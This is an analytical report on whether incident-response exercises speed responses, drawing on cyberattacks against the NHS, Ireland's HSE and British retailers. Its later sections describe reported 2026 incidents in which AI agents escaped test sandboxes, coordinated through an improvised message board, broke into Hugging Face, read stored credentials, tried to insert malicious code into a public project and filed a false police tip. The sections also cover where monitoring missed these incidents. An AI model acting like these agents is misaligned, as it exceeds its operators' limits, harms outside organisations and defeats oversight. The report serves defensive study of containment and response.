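Marsh McLennan left response planning out of its 2023 report, *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, because the report covered only measures that should have a large effect on how often attacks succeed, as opposed to how severe they are. It is therefore surprising that response planning did so well two years later in the company's study of how often organisations had claims.

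One explanation is that exercises expose weaknesses that companies then fix. For example, an exercise might show that nobody monitors the network at weekends, and the company might then pay for weekend monitoring that stops the next attack. Marsh McLennan favours this sort of explanation, but Computer Weekly's *Incident response planning cuts the risk of claiming on cyber security insurance* reports that the company considers it possible but unproven. Practice could also help if trained staff stop intruders before they cause a material event. Alternatively, well-run companies may hold more exercises and have fewer breaches for other reasons.

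Marsh McLennan has a commercial interest in the result. It says it has "long advocated" response planning, and Recamara, in *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims*, expects brokers to use the finding to push clients to run drills. But the company also has a reason to get its numbers right, because it planned to use such results in its own model of cyber losses.

The organisations answering the questionnaire also stand to gain, since evidence of good security can help them get better insurance terms. Some may say they hold regular exercises when they held a single exercise three years ago. If such exaggeration is equally common among organisations that later have a breach and those that don't, it would make any real benefit from exercises look smaller.

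### How better monitoring could explain the difference

The study could find a difference of 13% even if exercises had no effect. In this made-up example, good monitoring halves the chance of an event, and organisations that hold exercises are more likely to have good monitoring.

| Group | Organisations | Chance of an event | Events in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises, good monitoring | 250 | 6% | 15 |
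| Exercises, weak monitoring | 50 | 12% | 6 |
| No exercises, good monitoring | 200 | 6% | 12 |
| No exercises, weak monitoring | 100 | 12% | 12 |

The 300 organisations that hold exercises have 21 events (7 per 100), and the other 300 have 24 (8 per 100). But exercises make no difference to the rate among organisations with the same quality of monitoring.

The assumption about monitoring is close to what Marsh McLennan found in the 2023 study, which compared questionnaires with a year of US claims from November 2020. Organisations without a basic security monitoring centre were 2.19 times as likely to have an event as those with one. Other differences between organisations may have inflated that ratio as well, because the analysts considered each measure separately while acknowledging that the measures "are correlated in actual practice". The 2025 announcement mentions no adjustment for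 this.

Another result from 2023 shows how misleading such comparisons can be. The analysts divided the event rate among organisations without a measure by the rate among organisations with it, so a ratio above 1 suggests that the measure helps. The ratio for requiring administrators to use multi-factor authentication was 0.85, meaning that organisations with this requirement were about 18% more likely to have an event.

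Marsh McLennan interpreted the result for the extra login check as no discernible effect, which is sensible because such a check is very unlikely to cause breaches. But the 13% reduction for exercises corresponds to a ratio of about 1.15, which is no further from 1 than the ratio for the login check. The 2025 study may have had more data, but a simple comparison is not enough to support a difference of this size.

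Industry could matter as much as security measures. In the 2023 study, 18.8% of educational organisations had an event during the year, compared with 7.0% of manufacturers. If manufacturers hold more exercises than educational organisations, exercises will appear to prevent breaches even if they do nothing. A better study would compare organisations in the same industry with similar size and security, or follow organisations before and after they start holding exercises.

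### IBM's figures on the cost of a breach

IBM's annual breach report comes closer to measuring the quality of a response, because it covers only organisations that had a breach and estimates what each breach cost. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, collects the data and IBM analyses them. The 2026 edition draws on interviews about 602 organisations in 16 countries, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). IT Brew's *AI powers a 12% YOY increase in data breach costs* reports that the breaches happened between March 2025 and February 2026. The average breach cost $4.99 million, up from $4.44 million in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025).

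IBM examined 30 factors that might raise or lower the cost of a breach. The largest saving was $253,805, for building security checks into software development, according to Cycode, which sells software-security tools. Any saving IBM listed for response planning or testing was therefore smaller than $253,805, which is about 5% of the average cost.

This gives a rough ceiling on what exercises might be worth to an average company. If 8% of companies have a breach each year and a tested plan saves $250,000 per breach, the plan saves an average of $20,000 a year. That would easily pay for an afternoon's tabletop exercise, but perhaps not for a large functional one. A company whose breaches could harm many outsiders would have reason to spend more, because the cost of that harm may never appear in its accounts.

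Even a saving of that size could come from differences between companies. The average breach in the United States cost $11.5 million, according to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. If the share of American companies were about four percentage points lower among companies with tested plans than among the rest, that alone would make their average cost roughly $250,000 lower. Analysts can adjust for country, but adjusting for how competent a company's managers are is much harder.

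The estimates also depend heavily on the comparison. eSecurity Planet reports that extensive use of AI in security saved $1.93 million per breach. Cycode reports that AI and automation saved less than $253,805, the largest saving among the 30 factors. The first estimate is more than seven times the second, though they needn't match because the first comparison singles out extensive users.

IBM's method could also hide a benefit of exercises. If exercises help companies stop simple intrusions before they become breaches, the breaches those companies still have would be unusually difficult. These companies' average cost per breach could then be higher than other companies', even though the exercises had saved them money overall.

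### WannaCry and the untested plan

After-action reports from simulated attacks, such as the US government's Cyber Storm series, can show where participants struggled. Official reviews of real attacks can also show how much such difficulties mattered.

On 12 May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware began locking computers around the world and demanding payment. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other NHS services in England. NHS England estimated that the attack led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments.

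The Department of Health had written a plan for a cyberattack, including who should do what, but had not tested it with local organisations. The NHS had not rehearsed for a national cyberattack either. The National Audit Office blamed the lack of rehearsal for confusion about who was in charge and for communication problems. NHS England's emergency team first heard of the attack at 1:06 pm, declared a major incident at 4 pm and did not decide to lead the response until 6:45 pm.

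Meanwhile, hospitals were reporting the attack to NHS England, NHS Digital (the agency that ran national NHS computer systems) and the police. Many could not use email because WannaCry had infected their systems or they had shut them down as a precaution. Staff used WhatsApp on their own phones instead, which worked well although it was not an official channel. NHS England's IT team had no on-call arrangements, so its staff came in voluntarily.

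A tabletop exercise would probably have shown that it was unclear who should lead, and perhaps that there was no on-call rota. Participants could more easily have overlooked the loss of email in a discussion, but they would soon have noticed it in a functional exercise with email switched off. Some delay was probably unavoidable. NHS England found that a cyberattack was less visible than a transport accident and not confined to one area, so it took longer to work out what was happening.

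Faster central leadership might have prevented disruption at some hospitals. Of the 80 affected trusts, 46 had no reported infection. Some of them shut down systems on their own initiative because they had not received timely central advice. Others lost access to records because they shared systems with an infected trust, and better advice might not have helped them.

A response exercise was less likely to solve the problem at the other 34 trusts. WannaCry exploited a weakness in Windows for which Microsoft had issued a fix in March. NHS Digital had told trusts to install it on 17 March and again on 28 April, but it had no power to make them. It had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Most of the infected devices ran a version of Windows that the fix would have protected.

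The NHS also benefited from general preparation and luck. NHS England used its existing emergency procedures to protect urgent care, and 20 of the 25 infected trusts that ran acute hospitals kept treating emergency patients throughout the weekend. On the evening of the attack, a security researcher found and activated a "kill switch" that stopped WannaCry from locking more devices.

### Ireland's health service and the missed warnings

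The 2021 attack on Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) lasted much longer. *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE's board commissioned from the consultancy PwC, describes how an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet on 18 March. The attacker spent eight weeks inside the network before launching ransomware at 1 am on 14 May.

Several people noticed the attacker before then. One hospital identified malicious activity on 10 May, and another passed alerts to the HSE's central IT office on 12 May. The next day, the antivirus provider emailed the HSE's security team about unresolved threats. The HSE did not open an incident investigation in response to any of these warnings, but one hospital and the Department of Health stopped attacks on their own networks on 13 May.

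The HSE therefore took 57 days to detect the attack, counting from the first infection to the morning when staff recognised an incident. Containment was much faster. Hospitals reported locked systems at 2:50 am, and later that day the HSE removed the attacker's access by shutting down all its IT systems.

An exercise that began with locked computers would have missed the stage when the HSE lost the most time before containment. To rehearse that stage, an organiser could send the security team a realistic alert and see whether anyone investigates. An AI company could test its staff the same way by emailing a complaint about one of its agents to its public contact address.

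Recovery then took more than four months. PwC found that responders could not initially focus on the most urgent tasks because nobody had listed in advance which clinical systems to restore first. According to The Stack, the HSE also lacked documented procedures for responding to a cyber incident. It had lost email and its networked phones, so staff communicated by mobile and older analogue phones, by fax and in person.

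An exercise could have revealed that the list was missing, but somebody would still have had to write it by working out which clinical services depended on which of more than 1,000 applications. Exercises would have done even less about the HSE's basic weaknesses. It had only about 15 full-time cybersecurity staff for more than 70,000 devices, and nobody had updated the antivirus software on the first infected computer for over a year. The network had few internal barriers to stop an attacker from moving between organisations. The HSE already knew about some of its security problems but had made limited progress on them over several years.

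PwC credits the HSE's experience of managing the COVID-19 crisis with improving its response. Like South Korea after MERS, the HSE had learned from an emergency rather than a simulation. But it had not learned from the pandemic how to reach all its staff without email. The HSE was also lucky, because the attacker posted a link to a decryption key six days after launching the ransomware. PwC thought recovery would have taken considerably longer without the key.

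### Marks and Spencer and the Co-op

Two British retailers, Marks and Spencer (M&S) and the Co-op, suffered similar attacks within about a week of each other in April 2025. Both had rehearsed, according to evidence given to Parliament that July. The committee's chair said M&S had run scenario-planning workshops before the attack, as recorded in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Rob Elsey, the Co-op's digital chief, said its directors had played through "this precise scenario", according to the transcript published by Beyond the Vote.

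| | M&S | Co-op |
|---|---|---|
| How attackers got in | Impersonation, partly involving another company | Impersonation of a colleague to reset an account |
| Time before staff noticed | Two days | About an hour after the account reset |
| Structure of systems | Old and new systems closely connected | Separate zones for shops, payments and online sales |
| Main disruption | No online shopping for nearly seven weeks | About two weeks of manual work in depots and offices |

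M&S expected to lose about £300 million in profit before any insurance payments. The Claims Journal's *UK Companies Should Have to Disclose Major Cyberattacks, M&S Says* (2025) reports how long M&S's online shop was closed. The Co-op avoided ransomware, but the attackers copied its members' names, contact details and dates of birth.

M&S's chairman, Archie Norman, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the company had shut down systems to protect them and then found it very difficult to restart them safely. Connections between old and new systems made it harder to confine an attacker to one part of the network. M&S did not attribute its slow recovery to a lack of rehearsal. It had already trebled its cybersecurity staff to 80 over two or three years. Staff noticed the attack on a Saturday afternoon and the crisis team met at 10 pm that day, so slow mobilisation doesn't appear to have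 been the main problem.

Elsey said the Co-op's rehearsal "definitely paid dividends" because directors knew what role each of them would take. This is plausible, and he had just been through the attack, but he was describing his own company's preparations. The Co-op's faster detection and better separation of systems could explain most of the difference between the two companies even if neither had held an exercise. The Co-op's staff may also have been more alert because they knew from the news that M&S was in trouble. Norman said M&S planned to review its response with help from outsiders, and that review may produce firmer evidence than two hours of questions to executives.

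Exercises may still have contributed to the Co-op's stronger defences. Elsey said the Co-op paid outsiders to simulate attacks and used the results to decide its annual security spending. If one of those tests led the company to separate its payment systems from its offices, that test may have helped more than any practice the directors had. But Elsey didn't link the separation to a particular test.

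Both companies had to fall back on manual work. M&S's general counsel, Nick Folland, advised other businesses to make sure they could operate with pen and paper. The Co-op already had paper-based backups, but its general counsel, Dominic Kendal-Ward, said their value depended on how often the company tested them. He also said the most useful preparation was settling how people would make decisions under pressure, because nobody could know in advance which systems an attack would affect.

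## How AI developers responded to real agent incidents in 2026

In 2026, several organisations had to respond to AI agents they were running themselves, rather than to outsiders like those behind the cyberattacks on health services and retailers. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each reported control incidents, in which agents breached their operators' limits without anyone instructing them to. Most of these incidents happened during tests of how well the agents could hack. The organisations' reports give many of the times when staff got a warning, made a decision or told the people affected.

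### The Hugging Face timeline

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had meant to seal them off from the internet. The timings below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date (UTC) | Event |
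|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff investigate, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July, 19:50 | After a service fails, responders find unusual activity on it and open a security incident |
| 7 July | Staff resume the hacking tests |
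| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
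| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

The alert on 19 July came 11 days and 12 hours after the agents regained internet access. Responders began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert.

The time to detect depends on which event is counted as the start of the harmful activity. It was just over eight days from 04:38 on 11 July, when agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face, and nearly eight weeks from the first unauthorised internet access in late May. The time to contain is also uncertain, because 17:37 is when responders started stopping runs, not when they finished. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of research models mainly responsible. On 29 July it shut down another version that it had missed.

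A faster response on 19 July could not have protected Hugging Face, because the break-in had ended six days earlier. To protect Hugging Face, responders would have had to stop the runs within about 76 hours of the agents regaining internet access. An alert at noon on 10 July would probably have given them enough time, even if they had responded as slowly as they did on 19 July. The missing alert therefore mattered much more for Hugging Face than the delay in stopping the runs.

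The slow stop mattered more to OpenAI itself. At 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets on the company's systems, including credentials for its security-monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't say when responders traced the alert to ExploitGym, so outsiders can't tell how much of the five and a half hours they spent investigating, deciding what to do or carrying out the stop. Practice could speed up all three, but if the company lacked a quick way to find and stop the right runs, it also needed better software.

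The three alerts came on Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July and Sunday 19 July. The last arrived at 5:03 am in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. OpenAI doesn't blame the timing for any delay, and its on-call staff may have been awake elsewhere. Still, an exercise held on a weekday afternoon with every manager present would not have tested the conditions that responders faced.

This timeline comes mostly from OpenAI's account of its own conduct. The company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what the agents did, but their remit excluded OpenAI's investigation process and planned fixes, and they did not see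 the company's report before publication. OpenAI's admissions of error are credible because it had little reason to invent them, but no independent party has published a check on whether it left out other errors.

### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had three good opportunities to act before its agents reached Hugging Face. The internal team made its observations about six weeks before the break-in. A month later, responders investigating the 27 June alert also found the message board and traced it to an ExploitGym run. OpenAI does not explain why on-call staff advised against stopping that run. They may have thought aggressive behaviour was normal in a test that asks agents to attack software.

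On 5 July, responders found evidence that somebody had gained administrator-level control of the failed service. They took it offline, and a rebuilt version was running about five and a half hours after they opened the incident. The repair was quick, but the incident response leaders did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Staff resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

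At least two groups inside OpenAI had therefore seen the message board before the leaders decided how to respond to the July incident. Similarly, hospitals in Ireland noticed an intruder, but the health service did not open an investigation.

OpenAI describes its mistakes differently in two documents from the same day. In the technical report, it writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it writes that they "should have", and adds that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

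Hindsight makes these warnings look clearer than they were. The Axios article *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists the observation in May and the alert in June, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts its staff investigated and rightly dismissed. If there were hundreds, the advice of 27 June looks like an ordinary mistake. The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then responders had evidence of a serious compromise.

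OpenAI also missed a chance to discover its involvement sooner. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Three days later, Hugging Face told OpenAI that the address of one of OpenAI's servers had appeared in the investigation. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face had found that address, so it is unclear whether a fuller conversation on 17 July would have revealed OpenAI's involvement. By the time OpenAI realised that its models were responsible, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

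### AISI's one-hour stop

AISI's incident also began in a hacking test. Across 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real-world harm.

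The agent's activity took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff began reviewing its activity within minutes. They ended every run and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders had taken more than five times as long to begin stopping runs.

AISI's speed doesn't prove that it was better prepared. It had 122 runs to deal with, whereas Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. AISI's staff also quickly found a malicious contribution to a real project, which was plainly outside the test. And OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident only a week earlier, so AISI's staff had a recent reason to suspect a serious incident.

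AISI was much slower to detect the activity, which had gone on for up to three days. The alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI acknowledges that monitoring designed for the test could have caught or blocked the behaviour sooner. The reviewer who rejected the malicious code probably prevented more harm than the quick stop did.

AISI spent six days after the alert reviewing all the runs before it told OpenAI, whose model was responsible for two of the 19 actions. OpenAI (2026) gives the date of this notice as 3 August in its account of incidents at its outside testers, published the next day. A developer might prefer an early warning with few details, because it could be running the same model elsewhere.

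### Anthropic's search through old transcripts

Anthropic found its first cases because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Staff found signs of unexpected internet access that day and stopped all cybersecurity tests. By the next day they had identified three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems.

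The earliest incidents happened in April, about three months or more before anyone noticed them. Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environments, had believed the agents had no internet access. The two victims Anthropic could initially reach had not noticed anything either.

Anthropic found the incidents on a Friday, then notified Irregular and began contacting the three victims the following Monday. That Wednesday, Irregular told OpenAI that a similar fault had let OpenAI's models attack a real website.

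The first search missed some runs with internet access and a fourth incident, which happened in January. Staff found them in August, at least six months after that incident, while collecting transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. In its later assessment, Anthropic says it searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

Anthropic also had to correct its first public explanation. On 30 July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend), because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic later concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and behaved recklessly, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what they believed. The company had wanted to disclose the incidents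 quickly, but it could have published the same facts on the same day without giving a cause.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police found the tip in their records marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to them.

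Anthropic told the Philadelphia police on 7 October that its AI model had submitted a false homicide tip, 81 days after the tip and two days before it published a report on this and other cases (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*). The police complained that Anthropic had taken months to tell them (Landymore, 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*).

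The news accounts do not include the date Anthropic discovered the tip. If staff found it on 6 October, the company was slow to detect it but quick to notify the police. If they found it in August, the company detected it quickly but was slow to notify the police. An exercise about notification could help only in the second case.

| Incident | Activity began | Staff noticed | People affected told |
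|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 July (renewed internet access) | 19 July | 20 July |
| AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | Date not given |
| Anthropic's first three cases | April at the earliest | 23–24 July | From 27 July |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | Date not given |
| False police tip | 18 July | Date not given | 7 October |

### Which delays could an exercise have exposed?

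The delays had different causes, and an exercise would have helped with some much more than others. The last column is a judgement, because nobody has tested whether exercises would have found these faults.

| Cause of delay | Clearest example | What could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | OpenAI gets no alert during the attack on Hugging Face | A functional exercise using the real monitoring |
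| Signal not understood | Leaders do not know about the message board on 5 July | A tabletop exercise |
| No agreed trigger for stopping | The run continues after 27 June | A tabletop exercise |
| Unclear decision rights | Possibly the restart on 7 July | A tabletop exercise |
| Late notification | Philadelphia police wait 81 days, if Anthropic knew earlier | A tabletop exercise, then a drill in contacting outsiders |

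A tabletop exercise would have been best suited to the problems of 27 June and 5 July. If a facilitator had given OpenAI's security, research and testing teams a scenario in June in which agents in a sealed test were leaving each other messages, someone from the internal team might have replied that this had already happened. The group would also have had to say whether it would stop the test, and differing answers would have shown that there was no agreed trigger for stopping. But this depends on inviting the right people, because an exercise for incident leaders alone could have gone smoothly without anyone mentioning the message board.

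There is only indirect evidence that decision rights were unclear. OpenAI plans to clarify them, but it doesn't describe anyone waiting for permission or arguing about who was in charge. It writes that on-call staff "advised" against stopping the run on 27 June, which leaves open who made the final decision.

Revealing the delay on 19 July would have required a functional exercise. In a discussion, an engineer could say "we'd stop all the ExploitGym runs" and everyone could move on. In a functional exercise, the engineer would have to find harmless dummy runs across the company's systems and stop them while a colleague timed the work. People are also more likely to find a model version like the one OpenAI missed until 29 July by searching than by talking.

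OpenAI could also have obtained some of the missing signals from software it already had. The software checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble (chain-of-thought monitoring), but it did not run on the tests involved in the incident. An organiser could have exposed this gap by planting a harmless imitation of a breach in one of these tests and waiting for an alert. A tabletop exercise might also have revealed it if somebody had asked which monitors covered the test and an engineer had known the answer.

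Neither kind of exercise was likely to reveal Anthropic's open internet connection. Everyone in a discussion would have wrongly believed that the test environment was sealed, and a response exercise would probably have started from the same assumption. Trying to connect to the internet from the test machines would have revealed the fault, but that is a technical test rather than an exercise. Exercises also could not have found the unnoticed incidents in old transcripts or the previously unknown software flaws that OpenAI's agents discovered.

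A tabletop exercise could have prepared Anthropic only partly for contacting the victims. The company could have decided in advance who would call them and how soon, and an exercise would have shown if it had not. But Anthropic couldn't have kept a contact list for every organisation that an agent might attack, and it initially failed to reach one of the three victims. A drill could still show how long staff take to find a security contact at an unfamiliar company.

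### How OpenAI plans to change its response

OpenAI is adding rules for misaligned agents to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. They cover four points:

- **Triggers.** The company will define which behaviours staff must escalate and how they should respond at each level of severity. Its examples include attempts to get around limits and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which staff had seen by 27 June.
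- **Escalation.** Warnings from employees, as well as automated ones, are supposed to reach the right responders. This addresses the failure in May.
- **Teams.** The plan will specify which security, safety and other teams must take part.
- **Decision rights.** The plan will settle who can pause or end a run, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

The last of these rights would have mattered on 7 July. A company that rehearses only the decision to stop could still restart too soon.

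OpenAI has also connected chain-of-thought monitoring to a system that alerts security and research staff, and aims to notify them within 30 minutes of concerning activity being discovered. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour. If responders can't confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. If both targets are met, the pause would come within about an hour, compared with more than five and a half hours on 19 July.

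This rule shifts the burden of proof from people who want to stop a run to those who want to continue it. But it might not have changed the outcome on 27 June. If staff had decided within half an hour that the agents' behaviour was harmless, they could have called the alert a false positive and let the run continue. The rule helps less when responders are confident and wrong than when they know they are uncertain. Frequent false alarms could make this worse, because each pause delays research and so gives staff a reason to dismiss alerts quickly.

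OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, early enough to prevent it if the team had stopped the runs. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident, and monitoring may work less well on behaviour that nobody has seen before. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its own incidents, one type would have missed the case the company considers most concerning, which involved Claude Mythos 5.

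OpenAI is also building tools to stop tests across the company by type of task or agent, and to end them automatically if nobody answers a page. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that blocks a suspected escape attempt and ends the task before alerting a person. This removes the delay before the first stop, but staff still have to work out what happened, whom to tell and whether to resume.

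### The record on earlier rehearsals

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI do not mention any rehearsal for such an event in their incident reports, but they may have held one. The reports concentrate on what the agents did and why safeguards failed, and a company might leave out an exercise because it seemed irrelevant or had gone badly. OpenAI had a response plan before the incident but does not say in its report whether staff had practised using it.

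The 2026 incidents therefore can't show whether rehearsal improves the response to a control incident. Even if AISI turned out to have held an exercise in June and OpenAI had not, the difference in the size of their tests could explain much of the gap between one hour and five and a half hours. Incident reports would be better evidence if they included the date of the last relevant exercise and which responders had taken part.

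OpenAI's plans have a similar gap. The company describes continuous automated attacks on its own technical controls, but doesn't mention any exercise for the people who will have 30 minutes to decide whether an alert is real.

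## Exercises that AI companies and governments have run

AI companies and governments hold exercises but have published little about them. Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these exercises improved the response to a later incident.

| Exercise | Who took part | Scenario | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's first AI exercise, June 2024 | More than 50 experts from governments and companies | Cyberattack involving an AI system | Lessons for a playbook |
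| CISA's second AI exercise, later in 2024 | AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure | AI security incident | Test of the draft playbook |
| Z.ai's live drill, 2025 or 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |
| OpenAI's "preparedness exercises" | Company teams | "A range of potential scenarios" | None |

### CISA's two exercises

The US cyber-defence agency, CISA, held its first AI exercise at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. The four-hour tabletop exercise included participants from companies such as Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. Cisco's *Enhancing AI Security Incident Response Through Collaborative Exercises*, a participant's account of one of CISA's exercises, also lists the FBI, the NSA and several smaller AI security companies.

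CISA did not disclose the scenario at the time, but it now offers scenarios from the series to other organisations. Its web page, *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, lists four objectives. Two were about how companies and governments share information and work together. The others were to examine companies' procedures for an incident with several stages and to find ways to improve response plans.

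Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told Axios that the exercise helped the agency learn whom to contact at each company, and helped companies learn whom to contact in government. This benefit is modest but useful, and CISA could check whether it lasted by calling the contacts a year later. Kyle Wilhoit of the security company Palo Alto Networks said the exercise also helped identify potential new threats. Both men spoke within about a week of the exercise, so their comments are evidence of how participants reacted to it, not of a better response to incidents.

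In the second exercise, CISA tested a draft of its playbook on companies that would have to use it. The final version, published in January 2025, guides organisations on sharing information voluntarily. Testing the draft was a sensible use of an exercise for diagnosis, because participants could point out confusing instructions while CISA could still change them. But CISA's page does not list the faults they found or the changes that followed, so outsiders cannot tell how much the test improved the playbook.

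CISA's first exercise concerned threats to an AI system and to connected systems. An incident counted only if it also disrupted the AI system's behaviour enough to require intervention, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. OpenAI faced a different problem in 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face and much of the harm fell on that company, which was outside the exercise's definition. Practice at sharing information could still have helped OpenAI to contact the company.

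### What AI companies have disclosed

In October 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson told Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, that the company holds exercises in which "teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". These sound like tabletop exercises. The statement doesn't specify how often OpenAI holds them, whether on-call engineers take part, or whether any scenario involves the company's own agents. It came three months after the Hugging Face incident, so the exercises may have begun only after it. Anthropic declined to comment, which isn't evidence that it does or doesn't hold exercises.

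The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides some earlier evidence. The Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, graded nine AI companies and sent them a survey, which five returned. In the survey, the Institute asked which parts of an emergency response the companies had in place, including "at least one full live emergency response drill/simulation" in the past 12 months.

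Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported such a drill. It also ticked every other item on the list, including a written response plan with a 24-hour duty roster. OpenAI chose "Other" and described its plans, on-call rotations and technical controls without mentioning a drill. Anthropic also chose "Other" and referred readers to its safety documents. The published table shows no answer to this question from Google DeepMind or Meta.

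These answers can't show which companies rehearse. A company that chose to answer in its own words might still have held a drill, and Z.ai gave no details that would let anyone check its answer. The wording is also imprecise, because "full live" suggests a functional or full-scale exercise rather than a drill.

A company can report a drill and still have weaknesses elsewhere. The Institute's expert panel gave Z.ai a D- overall, partly because the company had not published a safety framework, although the report also credits it with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure". Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, without reporting a drill.

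OpenAI's answer did include one real rollback, in 2025, when the company withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model too flattering and returned users to an earlier version. This is better evidence that the mechanism works than a rehearsal would be. But the rollback replaced a model that customers were using, whereas in July 2026 responders had to find and stop agents spread across the company's own tests.

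Companies also test the software that monitors their agents. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), Anthropic was focusing more on whether AI monitors can spot sabotage than on automatic shutdowns. These tests are useful because, as the 2026 incidents showed, a team can't respond to activity nobody has noticed. But they don't test whether the person who receives an alert at 5 am will understand it.

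Organisations with no exercise of their own can use a ready-made one. In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. Participants can learn what sorts of decisions they might face, but they are less likely to find faults in their own shutdown procedure, because the fictional system doesn't use it.

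### Rehearsing political fallout

Curi reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies are privately planning for a public and political revolt after a catastrophe. They think the most likely event is a large cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told her they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

The planning includes thinking through worst cases, but it focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives don't expect regulation to pass now and want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. OpenAI's spokesperson did not say that the company's preparedness exercises were part of this effort, so those exercises may also cover containment.

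Rehearsing for political fallout and rehearsing containment differ in several ways:

| | Political fallout | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Serious harm has already happened | An agent is still active, or may be |
| Main participants | Executives, lawyers, and policy and communications staff | On-call engineers, security staff and whoever can order a stop |
| Time available | Days to months | Minutes to hours |
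| Sign of success | Disputed, and depends on how politicians react | The agent has stopped and can't restart |

The last difference matters most for learning from an exercise. An observer can time whether responders meet OpenAI's 30-minute deadline for dismissing an alert or pausing the activity, but has no comparable way to check whether a briefing would persuade a senator. Even if the briefing did, the company's success might not be good for the public.

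Political preparation may help members of Congress make better decisions in a crisis if it teaches them how an agent can escape from a test. Executives who have practised saying "we don't know yet" may also be less likely to publish an explanation they later have to correct, as Anthropic did in July. But a company that has briefed Congress may still be unable to find the runs it needs to stop.

### What US agencies recommend

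In their October 2026 guidance defining control incidents, NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend exercises for such incidents. The guidance lists ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and the second includes running drills and simulations that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting.

To rehearse recovery, staff would have to decide whether it was safe to restart, the decision that OpenAI got wrong on 7 July. The guidance lists verifying and strengthening containment before resuming as a separate practice. To rehearse reporting, staff would practise contacting the affected organisations, notifying the government and deciding what to publish.

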